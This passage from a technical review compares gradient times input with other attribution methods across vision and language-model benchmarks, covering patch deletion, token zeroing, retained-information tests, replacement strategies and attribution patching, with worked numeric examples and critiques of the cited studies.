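A newer design avoids both the unnatural images and the holes that give away information. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divide each photograph into a grid of patches, delete one patch at a time and record how much the class score falls. They then compute the rank correlation between these falls and the summed attributions of the patches. A correlation of 1 means that the method ranks the patches in the same order as the falls in score.

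The network is first fine-tuned on training data in which half of the images have one random patch deleted, so that images with a missing patch are familiar to it. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position carries no information about the class, and the same fine-tuned network is used for every attribution method. Fine-tuning barely affected accuracy on intact photographs. For ResNet-50, that accuracy went from 76.12% to 76.92%, while accuracy on photographs missing the most damaging patches rose from 41.94% to 53.97%.

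The benchmark covers 23 methods, including gradient times input with and without its signs. Signed scores often did better than absolute ones, which contradicts earlier work. Hooker and colleagues had found that squaring the scores, which also discards the sign, slightly improved all three basic methods. But the two tests measure different effects. In Hooker and colleagues' test, removing a patch that counts against a class should hurt the retrained network, because the patch still contains information. In the patch test, removing it should raise the class score, which only a negative attribution can predict.

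The patch test suits gradient times input because deleting a patch sets it to zero, which is the method's own reference point. In a linear model, the summed scores would predict every drop in the output exactly, so any errors on a real network come from nonlinearity rather than from different definitions of "absent". The test shares Occlusion-1's weakness: two patches both appear unimportant if either one alone is enough for the class. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation because, they argue, any explanation simpler than the model has to approximate something.

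They also compared networks and found that two architectures designed to be explainable had better attributions than standard ones. A developer who needs reliable attributions might therefore gain from changing the model as well as the method. But they found a trade-off between a network's accuracy and the quality of its attributions.

By 2026 the most demanding comparisons used transformers. *Playing the Network Backward* tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on 565 photographs with the exact outline of each object marked. It used 50 separate images to tune every method that had settings, trying 2,021 configurations in all. The table gives the results with the settings that located objects best. The second column is the share of the attribution that fell inside the object. The third summarises the class score as the pixels with the highest attribution are removed, so lower values are better.

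| Method | Share inside the object | Score during removal | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| LRP-γ, which favours positive weights | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.10 |
| The paper's new method | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.17 |

The new method was best at placing its attribution inside the object, but AttnLRP was better at finding pixels that affected the network's score. These goals differ because a network may use the background, and a method that highlights the background scores lower on location. Choosing the new method's settings for the removal test instead improved its result to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP.

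KernelSHAP ranked first on a test that requires the highest-scoring point to lie inside the object, but its lead depended on how the test handles ties. KernelSHAP scores whole regions of similar pixels, so all the pixels in its top region tie for first place, and the test counts a success if any one of them is inside the object. When the researchers instead drew a single pixel at random from that region, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

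The main table omits gradient times input, although adding it would have taken only one extra multiplication per pixel value. Two related methods did well. One was AttnLRP, which Arras and colleagues showed is gradient times input with a modified backward pass. The other was LRP-ε, the best method in the removal test on VGG-16, which becomes identical to gradient times input as its stabilising constant shrinks to zero. Without results for gradient times input itself, readers cannot tell how much the modifications contributed to either result.

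## Gradient times input as a comparison method for language models

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's embedding in a table and uses the embeddings to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Gradient times input explains one of these logits by multiplying each number in an embedding by the matching partial derivative. Adding up the products gives one score for token $t$:

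$$A_t = \sum_k e_{t,k}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{t,k}}$$

Gradient times input is the dot product that Denil and colleagues used in 2014, except that it keeps the sign. As with pixels, the score estimates the effect of setting the input to zero, here a word's embedding, but no word has an all-zero embedding.

### One score per token

Some implementations summarise the products differently, which can change the ranking completely. Take three tokens with two-number embeddings:

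| Token | Products | Sum | Absolute value of the sum | Norm (length) of the product vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(3, -3)$ | 0 | 0 | 4.24 |
| B | $(1, 1)$ | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| C | $(-2.5, 0)$ | −2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The sum ranks B first, its absolute value ranks C first, and the norm ranks A first. Only the sum estimates the effect of removing the token. The absolute value gives the size of that effect but not whether the token counts for or against the prediction.

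The norm of the elementwise product of gradient and embedding is hard to defend because it depends on the coordinates of the embedding space. Suppose token A has the embedding $(3, 3)$ and the gradient $(1, -1)$. If we rotate all embeddings clockwise by 45 degrees and adjust the model's weights to undo the rotation, the embedding becomes $(4.24, 0)$ and the gradient $(0, -1.41)$. The norm of the product drops from 4.24 to 0 although the model computes the same thing, while the sum of the product's entries stays at 0.

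The sum still depends on where zero lies, as it did in the shift test on digits. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token embedding. If a constant vector $m$ is added to every token embedding and subtracted from every position vector, the totals don't change, so all later activations stay the same. (If the model also uses the embedding table to compute its logits, that copy must stay unchanged.) But each token's score changes by the dot product of $m$ and the gradient for that token. With $m = (1, 0)$, token A's score rises from 0 to 1. Subtracting the average embedding before multiplying removes this dependence, though the average embedding isn't a word either.

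### Zeroing tokens in Llama and other models

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared their new method with gradient times input and other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks were completing factual statements, answering questions about a passage and judging film reviews. They tracked the probability of the correct next token in two tests, first replacing the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros, then zeroing all the others instead. The table gives the area under the probability curve from the second test minus the area under the curve from the first, so higher is better.

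| Method | Facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Gradient times input was practically no better than random on facts and reviews. On facts, it was 1.5 points better than random scores on Llama 2 and 5.2 points better on Mistral, but 0.7 and 4.4 points worse on two Qwen models. It found useful tokens in the passages, but its total was less than half that of Integrated Gradients.

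A mismatch between the method and the test can't explain these results, because the test removes tokens by zeroing them, which is exactly the change that gradient times input tries to estimate. The normalisation layers described earlier are a more likely cause. For a single feature, Llama's version amounts to

$$F(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $x = 3$, the output is almost 1, and setting $x$ to zero reduces it to zero. But shrinking $x$ slightly barely changes the output, so gradient times input gives a score of 0.001. Integrated Gradients from zero gives the full score with enough steps. With 16 equal steps, evaluated at the far end of each, it gives only 0.25, because nearly all the change in the output happens when $x$ is close to zero.

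Jantsch and colleagues also measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the logit on 200 of the facts. The normalised gap was 1.01 for gradient times input. If the gap was divided by the logit, scoring every token zero would give exactly 1, so the scores summed to almost zero, as expected if normalisation cancels them. The new method's gap was 0.73, which is better but still far from completeness.

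Layer-wise Target Propagation is gradient times input with a modified backward pass, much like AttnLRP. It starts from the output vector of the predicted token and passes it backwards through the network, holding the normalisation divisors constant and splitting the credit for each product between the factors. It then takes the dot product with each token's embedding. The comparison leaves out the most relevant alternatives, which are AttnLRP and the version that simply treats attention weights and divisors as constants. The results therefore show that modifying the backward pass helps, but not that this modification is better than the existing ones.

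The tables from Jantsch and colleagues contain exceptions to their claim that their method consistently achieves the highest faithfulness. On film reviews with Llama 2, average attention scored 31.85 and their method scored 26.32. On facts with the smaller Qwen model, DePass, which tracks each token's contribution forward through the network, scored 20.50 and their method scored 15.83.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) suggests that the methods missing from the comparison might have performed similarly to each other. For mistakes made by language models, it counted how many of the highest-scoring tokens had to be masked before the model dropped its wrong answer. AttnLRP needed 1.7 tokens on average, CP-LRP, which holds attention weights constant, needed 2.0, and a standard gradient method needed 3.7. CP-LRP, the simpler modification, therefore achieved most of AttnLRP's improvement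 over the gradient method.

### Tests that reward keeping more words

Tests that zero tokens in order of their scores use only the ranking. A newer kind of test also uses the size of the scores, by scaling them to between 0 and 1 and keeping each token at random with a probability equal to its scaled score. The sufficiency version checks whether the output stays close to the original when high-scoring tokens are likely to be kept. The comprehensiveness version makes those tokens likely to be removed and checks how much the output changes.

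Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with larger scores keeps more words and can rank higher for that reason alone. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a sufficiency of 0.132, while gradient times input kept 19 words and had a sufficiency of 0.086. Random scores beat every established method in that comparison.

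Huang and Chan corrected for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, scores of $(0.64, 0.36, 0.04)$ keep about one of three words on average. Their square roots, $(0.8, 0.6, 0.2)$, keep 1.6 on average and rank the words in the same order. They then averaged the results over shares from 5% to 95%, using five datasets and two models, Llama and Mistral.

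With the number of words held equal, gradient times input averaged 0.504 on sufficiency for one model and 0.467 for the other, within 0.001 of the best method in both cases. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, averaged 0.487 and 0.454. On comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM came first with 0.919 and 0.520, compared with 0.878 and 0.493 for gradient times input.

The larger of those two leads comes almost entirely from one dataset of yes/no questions, BoolQ, on which Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 and gradient times input 2.195. (Scores can exceed 1 when removing the chosen words changes the output more than zeroing the whole text does.) On the other four datasets, both methods averaged about 0.55. When scores have such different ranges, one dataset can determine which method has the higher average.

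Tuning was also unequal. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan tried five settings for the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses and kept the best. They ran most competing methods with default settings and gave Integrated Gradients only 16 steps, although language models often need hundreds. The Integrated Gradients result may therefore reflect the small number of steps more than the method itself.

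They also ran insertion and deletion tests. In their version of the insertion test, lower values are better, and gradient times input beat Grad-ELLM by 0.144 to 0.175 on Llama and by 0.143 to 0.174 on Mistral. In the deletion test, Grad-ELLM was slightly ahead on both models. As in the other results, gradient times input was better at finding a few words that preserve the prediction, while Grad-ELLM was better at finding words whose removal damages it. Reporting only one kind of test could therefore make either method look better.

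Gradient times input again did reasonably well on sufficiency with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Its comprehensiveness was 0.372, slightly below the 0.377 for random scores, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did even worse.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Jantsch and colleagues, who found gradient times input no better than random on film reviews. Huang and Chan used the same Llama model and also zeroed embeddings, but on sufficiency the method beat random scores on film reviews with both of their models. The two studies used different reviews and test details, and they may also have differed in how they turned a vector of products into one score.

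### What replaces a removed word

Both of these papers zero the embeddings of removed tokens. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares two other ways of removing words. One deletes them, and the other replaces them with words from other examples, after filtering out words that would reveal the answer. For each explanation, *ICE* keeps the top 20% of tokens and checks how often these preserve the prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size.

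In one example, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty input. Attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Keeping only those two words gives a probability of 0.72, so they preserve $0.22 / 0.28 = 79\%$ of the signal and beat 92% of random sets. Filling the gaps with unrelated words lowers the probability to 0.61, so the same two words preserve 39% of the signal and beat 68% of random sets.

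The choice can reverse which method performs better. The table shows how often two methods beat random sets with Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Attention narrowly wins when the researcher deletes words but loses badly when the researcher replaces them, the largest gap Basu and Chakraborty found for attention. They don't define their gradient method, so these figures aren't evidence about gradient times input in particular. Across seven models and four tasks, switching between deletion and replacement moved attention across their threshold for positive evidence in five of 28 cases.

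Replacing words with special symbols caused even more trouble. On GPT-2, attention beat 59.8% of random sets when the researchers deleted words, but only 12.9% when they replaced them with a symbol for unknown words. The gradient's score fell from 52.8% to 22.0%, so the order of the two methods reversed here too. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that masking makes models of this kind produce degenerate output. Tests that use zero embeddings may have the same problem, because zero embeddings are also unlike anything in the training data.

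The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. With GPT-2 on e-SNLI under the standard prompt, attention beat random sets 63.7% of the time and the gradient did so 14.7% of the time. Under a prompt that asked for true, false or unknown, the figures were 65.9% for attention and 68.6% for the gradient.

Replacement can also bias the test, since the new words can hint at the answer or conflict with the words that remain. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results from at least two procedures and treating any disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. I think they're right, and their advice applies equally to claims that a new method beats gradient times input.

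A removal test can also favour methods that represent missing text the same way it does. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) used the embedding of the end-of-text symbol as the reference point for Integrated Gradients, and their removal test overwrote sentences with the same symbol. Another method they compared scores each sentence by overwriting it with that symbol and measuring the drop in probability, which is nearly the same procedure as the test. They didn't include gradient times input, which would need the same symbol as its reference point for a fair comparison.

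Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid a single replacement altogether. They compare the probability of the model's response $r$ given the full prompt $p$ with its probability when the token at position $t$ is unknown:

$$A_t = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p \text{ without } p_t)}$$

The denominator is the response's average probability over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token in that position. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.6 with the actual token and 0.1 with the only plausible alternative. If the two tokens are equally likely, the denominator is 0.35 and the score is 0.54. If the rest of the prompt makes the actual token 98% likely, the denominator is 0.59 and the score is only 0.02.

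A token that the reader could have guessed therefore gets almost no credit, even if zeroing its embedding would ruin the response. Gradient times input could give the same token a high score without being wrong, because the two methods define a token's absence differently. The experiments cover eight small models and seven prompts, which is enough to illustrate the method but not to rank it against others.

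### Answers that take several steps

Language models usually produce many tokens, and later ones depend on earlier ones. Suppose a prompt says that Anna has 3 apples, buys 2 more and then doubles her total. The model writes "5" and then "10". The gradient of the logit for "10" with respect to the prompt treats the written "5" as a fixed input, so it leaves out the effect that the 3 and the 2 had on "10" by leading the model to write "5".

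Walker and Ewetz include these indirect routes. They score every generated token against all the tokens before it, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one. They then multiply the scores along each route and add up the products. If "5" contributes 0.8 to "10" and "doubles" contributes 0.2, and "3" and "2" each contribute 0.5 to "5", then "3" and "2" each contribute $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ to the final answer and "doubles" contributes 0.2.

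They tested this with five underlying methods on Llama and Qwen models, working with whole sentences. On arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, it improved the coverage of the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons. It also did better in all of their main removal tests. The procedure would also work with gradient times input, but only after discarding its negative scores. A method that includes indirect routes could beat ordinary gradient times input on reasoning tasks even if its scores for individual steps were no better.

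### Attribution patching

Researchers also use gradient times input to find out which parts of a language model produce an answer. The most direct way to identify these parts is activation patching. For example, a model should complete the prompt "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". In a second prompt, Anna gives the keys away instead. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but overwrites one component's activation with its value from the second, then measures how the output changes. This takes a separate run for each component, so testing just the attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B takes 1,024 runs.

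Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If $a$ is a component's activation on the first prompt and $a'$ its activation on the second, the estimate is

$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken on the first prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every component. Arora and colleagues describe attribution patching as gradient times input rediscovered under a new name, and equivalent to Integrated Gradients with a single step.

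The reference point is now an activation that the model produces on real text, so the objection to zero embeddings no longer applies. A constant shift also makes no difference, because it cancels in $a' - a$. But the scores depend on the choice of the second prompt. A component that detects that the sentence needs a name will have much the same activation on both prompts, so its score will be near zero even though the model couldn't answer without it.

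The estimate can still be wrong when the effect isn't linear. If the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and patching changes $a$ from 2 to −1, the output falls by 2, but attribution patching predicts a fall of 3. If patching changes $a$ from −1 to 2, the output rises by 2, but attribution patching predicts no change.

Jantsch and colleagues included attribution patching in a second experiment, which ranked attention heads and individual neurons. They switched components off by setting them to zero and combined the results as they had for tokens. The table shows the totals on factual statements.

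| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 7.78 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| Gradient | 27.34 | 27.99 | 27.51 |
| Size of each attention head's activation | 92.77 | 90.24 | 70.04 |
| Attribution patching | 81.39 | 120.80 | 51.69 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 123.50 | 136.45 | 187.56 |

Attribution patching did far better than the plain gradient, but on two of the three models it did worse than ranking attention heads by the size of their activations, which uses no gradients. Layer-wise Target Propagation did best on all three. On GPT-2 Large, an older model without the gated units that Llama and Qwen use, attribution patching had a higher total than the new method on both tasks. Gating may explain part of the difference, because the gates multiply two values that both depend on the input, and an unmodified gradient gives each value full credit for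 the product.

These totals can exceed 100 because a model with only some of its components can give the correct token a higher probability than the complete model does. A method therefore scores higher when it leaves out components that lower this probability. Setting components to zero also favors methods that measure from zero, whereas attribution patching with a second prompt estimates the effect of a different change.

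A comparison with exact activation patching avoids the second problem. Jantsch and colleagues ran one for their own method, on 200 sentences like the one about the keys. The two methods' scores for the 1,024 heads had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was close to arbitrary. On the passage questions, scoring with the new method took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371. Comparing attribution patching with activation patching in the same way would have shown how much of the agreement comes from modifying the backward pass.

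RelP also modifies the backward pass. According to Arora and colleagues, later studies have used it to find neurons that affect a model's output on various tasks. AttnLRP goes further by splitting credit between the query and the key, the two vectors whose product determines how much one token attends to another. Attribution patching, RelP and AttnLRP all end with the same multiplication, so comparing them with the same second prompt would isolate the effect of the backward pass.
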